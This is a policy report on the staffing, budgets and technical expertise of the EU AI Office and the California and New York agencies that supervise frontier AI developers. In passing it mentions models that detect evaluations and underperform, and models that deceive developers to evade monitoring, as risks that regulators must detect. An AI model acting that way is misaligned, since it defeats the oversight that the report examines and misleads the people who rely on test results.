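# Staffing, budgets and technical expertise of frontier AI supervisory bodies

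## What the supervisors must do and how their capacity is counted

Frontier AI supervisory bodies are public offices that receive, check or enforce what the law requires of developers of the most capable AI models. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws. The EU assigns this work to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. California divides it among the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Technology and the attorney general. New York's law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and leaves most lawsuits to the attorney general.

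All three laws rely on self-assessment. A developer tests its own models for catastrophic risks, writes down what it found and how it manages those risks, and gives that account to the public or the state. The supervisor sees the tests mostly through this account, so how much it can add depends a good deal on whether anyone on its staff can tell a sound test from a weak one.

### The three laws

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do many kinds of task. Every provider of such a model must provide some basic documentation. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires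 providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, keep them secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The more exact deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice. Providers may use it to show that they comply, and most of the relevant ones have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under the part on catastrophic risks, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory promises to give the AI Office its safety framework, which describes how it assesses and manages such risks, within five business days of adopting it. It also promises a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and a first report on any serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The signatory must send the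 framework unredacted and may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began get a further year (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission can demand documents and access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn. Fines run to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*).

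Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework on their own websites and a transparency report with each new model. The report may be part of the "system card" that companies usually issue at a release. Neither document has to go to a state agency.

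The Office of Emergency Services also receives a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. It must also receive a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of the incident's discovery. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

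Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that rewrote it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The original version would have taken effect ninety days after becoming law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), changed the effective date to 1 January 2027.

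Much of the text follows California's word for word, including the definitions of who must comply. Most of the differences give the supervisor more work. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a large developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the new office's agreement. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

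The two US states define a critical safety incident more narrowly than the European code defines a reportable one. In the states, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European code requires a serious cybersecurity breach to be reported within five days even if nobody is harmed, so the same breach can be reportable in the EU but not in California.

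### Four tasks and one claim about biology

Supervisors receive filings, check that they are complete, judge whether their technical claims hold, and investigate or sue. These tasks call for different people. For example, a developer might release a model and report that it falls below the company's threshold for biological risk, which might be giving someone with basic training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen.

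To receive the report, an office needs a secure channel, a log, and someone to track deadlines. The work is clerical, but the office must protect the files because they may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, and New York's law has a similar rule. Even an office that only collected documents would therefore need competent IT staff.

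A lawyer or policy officer with a checklist can establish whether the report is complete without knowing any biology. In Europe, the developer must justify why the risk is acceptable, give all the evaluation results that bear on it, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also supply any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why it used none. In California and New York, the developer must provide summaries of its risk assessments and their results and state how far third parties were involved, which could plausibly be done in a few paragraphs.

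To judge whether the claim is true, a reviewer has to consider whether the model scored low because the testers did not try hard enough. The European code calls the remedy elicitation, which means technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do. The reviewer would want to know whether the testers used a version of the model without its safeguards, what tools they gave it, and how many attempts it had. The sample outputs help here, because a model that refuses a question can look the same in a table of scores as one that does not know the answer. The model may also have detected the test and underperformed, which the code's glossary lists as a form of deception.

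Under the code, evaluations should also have internal validity (the results are accurate for the setting of the test, with enough samples and proper controls), external validity (the results are informative about behaviour outside that setting) and reproducibility. A multiple-choice quiz on virology may have high internal validity and still be a poor guide to what happens at a laboratory bench. The code's examples of better evidence include human uplift studies, which compare how people do with and without the model's help, and stand-in tests for classified material. To judge such evidence, supervisors need at least one person who knows the biology and one who has built or run model evaluations. If they want to rerun a test themselves, they also need access to the model and the computing power to use it.

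Expertise alone would not be enough in the two states. A biologist at California's Office of Emergency Services would have to work from the published summary, which the developer may redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. SB 53 does not let the office demand the underlying data or test the model. New York's office may add reporting requirements by regulation, which could narrow the gap. The European AI Office can ask a signatory for more samples and, since August 2026, can demand access to the model itself.

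Investigating and suing require technical knowledge as well as lawyers. The EU's enforcement powers escalate, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the request for information as the foundation for the others, with fines for providers that do not respond or that mislead. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are conversations with a provider about how it assesses and reduces risk, and these go badly if only one side understands the evaluations.

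To prove that a false claim about biological risk broke the law in California or New York, the attorney general would have to show that the claim was materially false or misleading. Both states' laws exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Proving that a developer's reading of its own tests was unreasonable requires someone who can say what a reasonable reading would have been. An agency with good lawyers but no evaluators would struggle to bring such a case unless it hired outside experts. It could comfortably sue a company that never published a framework or never sent an incident report, because those cases don't require that expertise.

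The state laws do not require anyone to do all four tasks. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" incident reports from developers, but the law states no such duty for the internal-use summaries, published frameworks or transparency reports. New York's law follows the same pattern. Either state could meet the letter of its statute without employing anyone who can assess the biological claim. A small staff therefore limits what the state can find out, but is not by itself evidence that the state is neglecting a legal duty.

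### Counting people and money

Headcount is the number of people working in a body, or in a named part of it, on a given date. An authorised position is a post that a budget allows a body to fill, whether or not it has hired anyone. Technical staff are people who can judge or run model evaluations, security tests or training methods, as distinct from lawyers, policy officers and administrators. Public discussion tends to confuse these three measures.

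Total headcount is the figure most likely to overstate a supervisor's capacity. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) lists coordinating technical standards, commissioning research, representing the Commission in international forums and helping to develop a network of AI Factories among the AI Office's tasks, so many of its employees may never read a Model Report. Narrower counts also differ, depending on which units they include. In July 2026, The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 in that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined. The two figures are compatible, but neither is a count of technical staff. Politis also reported that the Commission expects about 40 more positions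 to become available during 2027, but adding these to the 71 would overstate the current workforce.

An estimate from California illustrates nearly every other confusion. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for senators shortly before the bill became law, reported the estimate from the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads. The department expected to need eight positions, at about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, including outside consultants. Describing this as "eight staff to enforce SB 53" would be misleading in several ways.

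The eight were attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. An IT specialist who keeps a reporting portal running does not count as technical staff in the sense above. The money for consultants might buy the missing expertise, but the estimate does not include a description of their work. If it did buy that expertise, a count of posts would understate what the department could do.

The first sum also covers a year in which the law would be in force for only six months, because California's fiscal year starts in July and the law took effect in January. That probably explains the rise to $2 million more than any growth in the state's ambition does. The same analysis lists $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 also provides for. The state expected to use contract workers for the planning, and the planning body was to dissolve once it had delivered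 its report. Someone totalling the cost of SB 53 could easily include this money, although it is temporary and pays for no supervision.

No one had appropriated the money either. The department said it could not absorb the costs and would need new funding from the General Fund, California's main pool of tax revenue. Such an estimate is an agency's opening position. The governor may propose a different sum and the legislature may enact another, and only the enacted budget authorises hiring.

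The estimate may describe the wrong agency's work. It covers the Department of Justice setting up reporting channels and reviewing incident reports, but the enacted law gives those tasks to the Office of Emergency Services. The most likely explanation is that the figures date from an earlier draft, in which developers reported to the attorney general. The author's statement in the same analysis still describes the bill that way.

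New York's law funds the new office through an assessment on the regulated companies. The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the law among the large developers, but the statute does not set a budget or a number of posts.

Staffing and budget figures can therefore be compared only if their dates and what they measure are clear, so this report gives both for every figure from here on. For staffing, the report specifies whether the figure counts people in post, authorised positions or posts that an agency hopes for, and which part of the body is covered. For money, it specifies whether the sum is an estimate, a proposal or an enacted appropriation, and whether the sum recurs.

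## The EU AI Office: staff, units and budget

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. It hires under the Commission's staff rules and draws on budget lines that also pay for other activities, so no single line in the EU budget shows what it costs. In mid-2026 it had more than 140 staff, about half of them in its two supervisory units and a little over a quarter in the unit that deals with frontier models.

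### What the six units do

The office opened in June 2024 with five units, which Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* listed by function. Within about a year, it had added a sixth for health and life sciences, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* also lists a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs.

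Four of the six units promote AI rather than regulate it. According to EUbusiness, the Excellence in AI and Robotics unit funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to bring generative AI into European industry. The AI Innovation and Policy Coordination unit tracks investment, sets up AI Factories and supports regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. The AI for Societal Good unit works with other countries in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. The fourth is the health unit.

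The AI Safety unit, which the Commission labels A.3, is responsible for frontier models. It identifies systemic risks in models and ways to reduce them. 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* describes it as the unit that implements and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The Regulation and Compliance unit, A.2, is harder to classify because its field is the whole Act, including banned practices, transparency rules and "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also contributes to investigations and sanctions, so a case against a frontier developer would need its lawyers. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a job notice for a legal officer in A.2, calls for someone who can investigate infringements, deal with member states, draft secondary legislation and help write guidelines. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a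 November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, lists a dozen sets of guidance in preparation, most of them about high-risk systems.

### Headcounts from 2024 to 2026

Public counts of the office's staff come from several sources. Kroet (2024), in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported the first hiring plan from the minutes of a meeting. The Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) covered the Commission's announcement shortly before the office opened. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, gave a critic's count in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reviewed the office's staffing in autumn 2025.

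The fullest official figures are from 2026, when Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many officials worked on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied, and Pisonero Hernández reported her answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk (2026) relayed a later count by the New York Times in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

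| Date | Whole office | Supervisory units | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 100 to be hired | | Kroet |
| May 2024 | more than 140 expected by June | | Law Society Gazette |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 people working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | more than 140 | over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
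| 28 July 2026 | | 36 in the safety unit | The Next Web |
| About 1 August 2026 | | 71 in the safety and compliance units together | Politis |
| Late September 2026 | | about 40 in the safety unit | Uuk |

The first two rows show planned staff numbers, and the rest show people in post. The planned 100 were new hires, while the 140 announced in May 2024 was a total that presumably included officials already working on AI at the Commission. The Commission said the office would have those 140 people when it began work on 16 June 2024. It had about 85 six months later, by Voss's count.

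The AI Office passed 140 staff only in 2026. It had grown by about two thirds in roughly a year and a half, although the 2024 announcement and Virkkunen's reply give the same number, which wrongly suggests no growth. The office also grew more slowly than the Commission intended. In autumn 2025, according to Transformer, it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Either it filled fewer posts than that or departures offset some of the hiring.

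The Commission's own page still gave the total as "more than 125" even after it was updated to mention a political agreement of 7 May 2026. That figure is consistent with 140 but is probably out of date.

The counts for the safety unit differ by a handful of people. Virkkunen put the number at "over 40", The Next Web later reported 36, and the New York Times reported about 40 two months after that. A few people may have left and others arrived, or only some of the counts may have included national experts on secondment. Subtracting the safety unit from the combined 71 leaves 30 to 35 people in the compliance unit.

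Out of a total staff of 140, the safety unit makes up between 26 and 29 percent, and the safety and compliance units together make up half. The share working on frontier models lies between these figures, depending on how the compliance unit divides its time. If that unit spent half its time on general-purpose models, which seems high given its other work, the share would be just under 40 percent.

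### How many of them are technical

Virkkunen told Müller that most of the safety unit's staff "have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity". Since the unit has 40 staff, at least 21 of them are probably technical. Pisonero Hernández did not report a more detailed breakdown or a definition of a technical background.

The emphasis on cybersecurity suited the question, since Müller asked it after the revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Cybersecurity specialists can judge whether a developer has protected its model weights or tested properly for hacking skills, but they would be much less able to judge the biological claim in the first section.

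Some individual appointments are public. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer also reported that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the AI Office in two rounds in 2024.

The title "technology specialist" covers more than technical staff in the sense used here, at least in the European Commission's latest recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It includes people who red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses) or study their internal workings, but also project managers, auditors, forecasters and social scientists who run surveys. All of these could be useful to a supervisor, but a forecaster can't necessarily tell whether a developer tried hard enough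 to bring out a model's abilities. In the same notice, the Commission seeks specialists in loss of control, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in cyber risks and in harmful manipulation, so it evidently wants more depth in each of these areas.

### New duties under the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus delayed parts of the AI Act and moved some supervision from national authorities to Brussels. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

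The Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is roughly the product that people use, such as ChatGPT, which is built on OpenAI's models. National authorities supervise most systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The office already had a role when the same company developed both the model and the system, and the Omnibus proposal made it the only supervisor of such systems. The proposal also put the office in charge of AI systems within very large online platforms or search engines, regardless of who made the underlying model. Politis described the same division of work when enforcement began in August 2026.

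If OpenAI sold a tool for screening job applicants that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but if a software company in Lyon built an identical tool on OpenAI's model, the French authorities would. The proposal kept the old arrangement for systems related to products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, so the rule about systems built on a provider's own model does not apply to them. ChatGPT now belongs to the AI Office on two grounds, because it runs on OpenAI's own model and because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, as Uuk noted.

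For the systems in its charge, the office takes over the work of a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale obey the rules. The financial statement attached to the European Commission's proposal lists the tasks, which include requesting training data and, for high-risk systems, source code where necessary, overseeing tests in real-world conditions, handling complaints and serious incidents, and imposing penalties. The proposal also made the Commission responsible for the outside checks that some high-risk systems need before they go on sale, though it could delegate them to private assessors and charge the provider. The office would also run an EU-wide sandbox from 2028.

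The Commission estimated that all this would take 53 full-time staff. It planned to find 15 of them inside the office: five officials, five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, three contract agents for the sandbox and two people for IT and administration. The other 38 would be new. Contract agents are EU employees who work on a contract, outside the permanent civil service.

The new posts cover only 38 of the 53 people that the Commission thought the added duties required, so the other 15 must move from existing work. According to the statement, the office's staff were already "fully allocated" to implementing the Act, and staff levels were sufficient only "for the current scope of supervision". If that was right, the office had no spare capacity in November 2025, and moving 15 people would leave a gap in its older work. None of the roles listed for these 15 is model evaluator,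 so the gap may fall mainly on the compliance unit.

No one can check whether 53 was the right number. The Commission's first performance indicator was the number of AI systems under the office's supervision, but it did not estimate that number and described the systems only as a "vast range". The statement also contains no figure for how many cases one official could handle.

Two points favour the Commission. It argued that the same people could learn from evaluating both a model and the products built on it. This is plausible for a general chatbot, but less so for a hiring tool, where much of the question is about discrimination. The heaviest duties will also arrive late. Politis reported that the Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until then, the new supervision mostly covers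 transparency rules and banned practices, including a new ban from 2 December 2026 on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

The Commission justified the 38 posts entirely by the new work on AI systems, so they were not meant to enlarge frontier supervision. Some of the recruits may still test frontier models, because the July 2026 recruitment notice covers both supervisory units and leaves placement to the office's "evolving needs".

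### Whether the 38 posts are among the 40

On 31 July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) described them as a team the EU had just rolled out. Also in July, the Commission published its call for about 40 contract agents to fill posts in units A.2 and A.3 during 2027.

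The number 38 does not appear in the Commission's call, and McNeil does not explain where it comes from. The 38 and the 40 are probably largely the same posts. The AP's figure matches the number of additional staff in the Omnibus financial statement. Those 38 were to be contract agents and seconded national experts, with their 2027 funding subject to that year's budget negotiations. The 40 are contract agents, also for enforcing the AI Act, and their posts also depend on the 2027 budget.

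The 40 openings in the call do not exactly match the 38 new staff in the statement. The statement budgeted for six months of their pay in 2026, which implies a mid-2026 start, but the call is for 2027. Up to five of the 38 may be national experts, whom the call does not cover. Some of the 40 openings could also be to replace people who leave, which happens regularly because first contracts last one year and nobody can stay more than six.

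If the posts are the same, the two units would grow from 71 people to about 110 by the end of 2027, assuming that nobody left and the office filled every post. If they are separate, the total would be nearer 150. The lower figure is safer for planning. It also implies a delay, because the Commission wanted the extra staff in place before the new duties began, and the first began in August 2026.

The European Commission hopes to fill these 40 posts, but in its call it reserved the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment". It also did not specify how many would go to technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

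### Where the money comes from

One figure given for the office's budget is €46.5 million. Transformer took it from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the £100 million the UK's AI Security Institute started with. Transformer did not specify which years the European figure covers or whether it includes salaries, so it may not be an annual budget.

The €46.5 million is more likely to be a sum for several years, or one that includes research contracts and other purchases, than a yearly wage bill. In its cost estimates for the Omnibus, the Commission expected 48 contract agents and national experts to cost €4.86 million in 2027, or about €101,000 each. Five permanent officials would cost €0.94 million, or €188,000 each. At those rates, 140 people would cost between €14 million and €26 million a year, depending on the mix of staff, so €46.5 million would cover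 their pay for roughly two to three years.

The office's funding has leaned on Digital Europe, the EU's programme for spreading digital technology, from the beginning. In February 2024, as Kroet reported, the Commission planned to finance the new office by reshuffling that programme's budget, and member states questioned the plan. The Omnibus takes the same approach. Its financial statement names three budget lines:

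- 02 01 30 01, support spending for Digital Europe, which pays the contract agents and national experts
- 02 04 03, Digital Europe's money for artificial intelligence
- 20 02 06, general administrative spending

The statement, which is attached to a proposal, estimates that the new duties would cost €4.1 million in 2026, €7.7 million in 2027 and €8.2 million after that, presumably per year. These figures include the pay of ten contract agents and national experts who already worked for the office, so they overstate the new funding for additional staff.

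Most of the money was to come from existing EU budget funds. For 2026 the Commission planned to pay the contract staff from the Digital Europe programme's administrative funds. For 2027 it planned to move money from the programme's budget line for artificial intelligence, so each additional supervisor leaves a little less for promoting AI. Unlike New York, the Commission did not plan to fund any of the posts from fees.

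Almost all of the sum would go to staff and their overheads. The statement includes €0.5 million a year for operational spending, which Digital Europe's work programme had already set aside for the office, and nothing for digital and IT investment. The Commission expected to extend IT tools it was already developing. The Commission may have money from other sources for computing power and outside testing, but the Omnibus added none.

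The 2027 posts now depend on a budget that the Parliament and the member states must adopt before the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*. In its negotiating position, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, asked for a cut of €435.5 million in the part of the budget that includes Digital Europe. Of that, €312 million would come from research and innovation and about €123 million from everything else in that part.

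The member states, acting through the Council of the EU, also wanted to hold non-salary support spending at its 2026 level. This would probably spare the contract agents' pay, but it could limit the office's other administrative costs for the new duties, which the Commission expected to rise from €0.2 million in 2026 to €1.4 million in 2027. Neither measure singles out the AI Office, and a few million euros is a small enough sum that the Commission could protect it if it wanted to. From 2028, the posts will depend on the EU's next seven-year budget.

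### Voss's call for 200 staff

In December 2024 Voss argued that units A.2 and A.3 should have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. He counted only about 30 of the office's 85 staff as working on implementing the Act. The Commission had promised 80 additional staff for that work a year earlier, he wrote, but seemed to have spread them across the office, including to work on international coordination and AI for societal good. The UK's institute already had more than 150 people, though the UK had no law to implement.

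Voss based his number on a comparison with the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Virkkunen had promised that this team would reach 200 people by the end of 2025, and Voss wanted "the same ambition" for AI. He thought most of the capacity should go to the most advanced models, because supervisors need expertise in every systemic risk as well as in markets and law. He did not estimate how many people each task would take.

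The Commission's closest thing to an answer is Virkkunen's reply to Müller, which addressed a different question. She pointed to the office's 140 staff and the technical backgrounds in its safety unit, and added that companies would have to answer the office's requests for information from August 2026. If Voss's figure of 30 and the summer 2026 figure of 71 cover roughly the same group of staff, the number working on the Act more than doubled in about twenty months.

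Seven months after Voss's deadline, the two units still had little more than a third of the staff he asked for. Another 40 people would bring them to just over half by the end of 2027, but by then they will also have the Omnibus duties, which he could not have counted in his request. The office is growing, as the Commission says, but the Commission also estimates that the Omnibus adds more work than staff.

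Voss was still dissatisfied in autumn 2026, when he told a POLITICO podcast that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. In November 2026, three civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about the Act's reliance on what developers declare about themselves. Their letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Only the technology specialists among the 40 recruits could do that work, though paralegals and operations staff would free up time for it.

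## California: posts and money in three agencies

California's SB 53 divides supervision of frontier AI among three existing agencies, and the state has no equivalent of the AI Office. The state budget for 2026–27, which began on 1 July 2026, gives the three agencies 11 authorised positions and about $3.4 million. Eight of the positions are at the Department of Justice. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries, has two, and the Department of Technology has one.

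### From the governor's requests to the Budget Act

Governor Newsom requested all three sums from the General Fund in his proposed budget for the year. The requests for Emergency Services and Justice appear in the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 5 March. The Department of Technology's request is in the same committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 23 April.

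| Agency | Authorised positions | 2026–27 | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 |
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Department of Technology | 1 | $360,000, plus the manager's pay | the manager's pay |
| Total | 11 | $3.18 million, plus the manager's pay | $2.72 million, plus the manager's pay |

The $360,000 is a one-time sum for temporary help or consultants and does not include the manager's pay. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Agenda Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration* (2026) lists the manager's post separately, as a continuing cost, and gives no figure for it. Elsewhere in the agenda, the department asks to move one post and $265,000 between funds, so a post there may cost roughly that much with benefits and overheads. On that assumption, the three agencies have about $3.4 million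 for SB 53 in 2026–27 and about $3 million a year afterwards.

None of the figures changed during the negotiations. The Assembly's spring budget plan recommended the Emergency Services and Justice requests without changes, and the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), dated 27 June, lists all three requests in the final agreement between the governor and legislative leaders. The Budget Act of 2026 then became law. In early September the Legislature passed a follow-up bill, *Assembly Bill No. 113* (2026), which amends the main General Fund items for both Emergency Services and Justice. Those items cover far more than SB 53, so the amendment alone does not show that the posts changed.

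Legislators spent little public time on the requests. The Senate subcommittees listed them as vote-only or non-discussion items, and the Assembly's staff suggested skipping the formal presentation of the Department of Technology's request to leave time for larger proposals. None of the three agendas contains an estimate of how many incident reports or risk summaries the state expected to receive. The number of posts is therefore the administration's judgement, which the public has no workload figures to check.

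The budget also does not show whether anyone holds these jobs. Authorised positions in California can stay empty for a long time. The same budget kept 356 vacant posts in various departments after the state had considered abolishing them. For a different team, which buys technology for the state, the Department of Technology expected to advertise five posts by August 2026, choose the candidates between September and January, and reach full capacity in April 2027. If hiring for the SB 53 posts follows a similar calendar, some of the new staff will start only around 1 January 2027, when the first annual reports under the law are due.

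None of the three requests covered the law's first six months, so the agencies had to start with existing staff or find money elsewhere.

### What the posts are for

The Senate agenda does not list job titles for the eight Justice posts in the 2026 request. The mix is probably similar to the department's 2025 estimate, which had the same number of posts at nearly the same cost and covered attorneys, analysts, IT specialists, legal secretaries and outside consultants.

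Justice has about $275,000 for each SB 53 post in the first year, less than in four other enforcement requests it made for the same budget. It requested $294,000 per post for work on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers, and $298,000 per post for work on social media warning labels. It also requested four posts at $300,000 each for a law on the transparency of AI-generated content, and a team to pursue illegal online gambling at $367,000 per post. The lower figure for SB 53 may just reflect more junior staff, but it leaves less money for the consultants who would have to supply the AI expertise.

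In its gambling request, Justice asked for $1.1 million a year to pay for two deputy attorneys general, a legal secretary and outside consultants. According to the Senate agenda, the department expected this team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years, with help from financial and software consultants and expert witnesses.

SB 53 gives the Department of Justice twice as much money. If all of it went to litigation at the same rate, the department could run two to four cases at once. The actual number is probably lower, because some of the eight posts are for analysts and IT specialists, and a dispute over whether a developer misread its own biological tests would need experts who are harder to find than those in a gambling case. The attorney general's November 2026 suit against OpenAI could take up much of this capacity if the same staff work on it.

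The two Emergency Services posts have a narrower purpose. They are for setting up one channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and another for developers to submit their summaries of catastrophic risk confidentially. The office must also report its findings on incidents to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. None of this work requires a technical specialist in the sense used here, except perhaps reviewing the incident reports.

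Emergency Services has $309,000 for each of these posts, which is more than it usually pays. It received $668,000 for three posts to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations, or $223,000 each. Two posts for a state guide to sharing information about AI and cybersecurity cost $463,000 in their second year, or $232,000 each. At those rates, two people would cost about $450,000, leaving $155,000 to $175,000 a year. The office could spend that on something else, such as a secure reporting system, or on hiring more senior people for the two posts.

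Counting the posts for the cybersecurity guide would overstate the number of AI supervisors in California. The posts come from a separate law, AB 979, which also gives the Department of Technology $408,000 for temporary help in 2026–27. These staff will help organisations share information about threats, but they will not review developers' filings. Funding for the Department of Technology's part ends after 2027–28.

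The 11 posts are a very small part of two large agencies and one smaller one. The governor's budget had 1,914 positions for Emergency Services and 6,093 for Justice. New staff can therefore ask colleagues for help, and those colleagues could be useful on cybersecurity. Emergency Services oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and Justice has a cybercrime section, so either agency could probably understand a report about stolen model weights. They would find it much harder to understand a report that a model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, because that would require someone who knows how developers train and monitor models.

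### Why Justice has eight posts and Emergency Services two

Emergency Services receives every confidential filing under SB 53 but has only a quarter as many posts as Justice, which receives no regular filings from developers. Events in the last weeks before the bill passed explain this apparent mismatch.

Justice assumed in its estimate that incident reports would go to the attorney general. An Assembly committee considered the 17 July version of the bill on 20 August 2025. By 5 September, the bill had been amended to send the reports to Emergency Services and leave the attorney general with enforcement. The Legislature passed it about a week later.

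Senate staff found that most of the 2026 requests were roughly consistent with the costs legislators had seen in 2025, except for the Emergency Services request under SB 53. The administration explained that late amendments had kept that office's costs out of the earlier fiscal analysis, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. Legislators therefore voted on the bill without a cost estimate for the office that would receive the filings.

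The Department of Justice is no longer responsible for incident reports, but it kept the posts. The simplest explanation is that it carried the old number forward. It may instead have reassigned the posts to enforcement, which would make sense because the attorney general is the only official who can sue under SB 53. The department would have little work for an IT specialist hired to run a reporting portal, but it could use another attorney or investigator.

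The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by Newsom, also requires the attorney general, who heads the Department of Justice, to publish an anonymized annual report on what whistleblowers at the developers have disclosed. This is a small task unless there are many whistleblowers.

Emergency Services receives incident reports, but Justice handles enforcement. If a developer submits a misleading report, someone at Emergency Services has to notice, decide that it matters and pass it to Justice. Neither of the two posts at Emergency Services has to be filled by a lawyer or an AI specialist. The eight people at Justice might be able to build a case, but they depend on the two at Emergency Services to spot it.

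The amendments removed another source of expertise. The July version required audits of large developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis, but the enacted law does not. Auditors' reports would have given the state an outside opinion on whether a developer was following its own safety framework. Without them, the state has to assess this with its own staff, hire consultants, or rely on the developer's account.

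### One manager and the 10^26 definition

The Department of Technology has the smallest staff of the three agencies and has to answer what is probably the hardest technical question. It must review SB 53's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and advise the Legislature on whether the threshold of 10^26 operations is still appropriate.

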